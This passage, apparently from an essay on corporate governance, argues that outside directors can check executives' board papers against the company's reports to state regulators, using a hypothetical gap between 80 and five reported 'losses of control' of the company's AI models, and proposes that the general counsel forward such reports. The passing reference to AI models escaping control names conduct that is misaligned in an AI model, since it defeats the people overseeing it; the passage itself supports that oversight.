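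Directors also gain a second account to compare with their board papers. If executives tell the state about 80 losses of control and tell the board about five, a director can spot the difference without knowing anything about AI. But she needs both documents, and none of the state reports reach her automatically. A board could fix this with a standing instruction that the general counsel send every outside director any report about the company's models on the day the company sends it to a regulator, with a list of the records used to write it.
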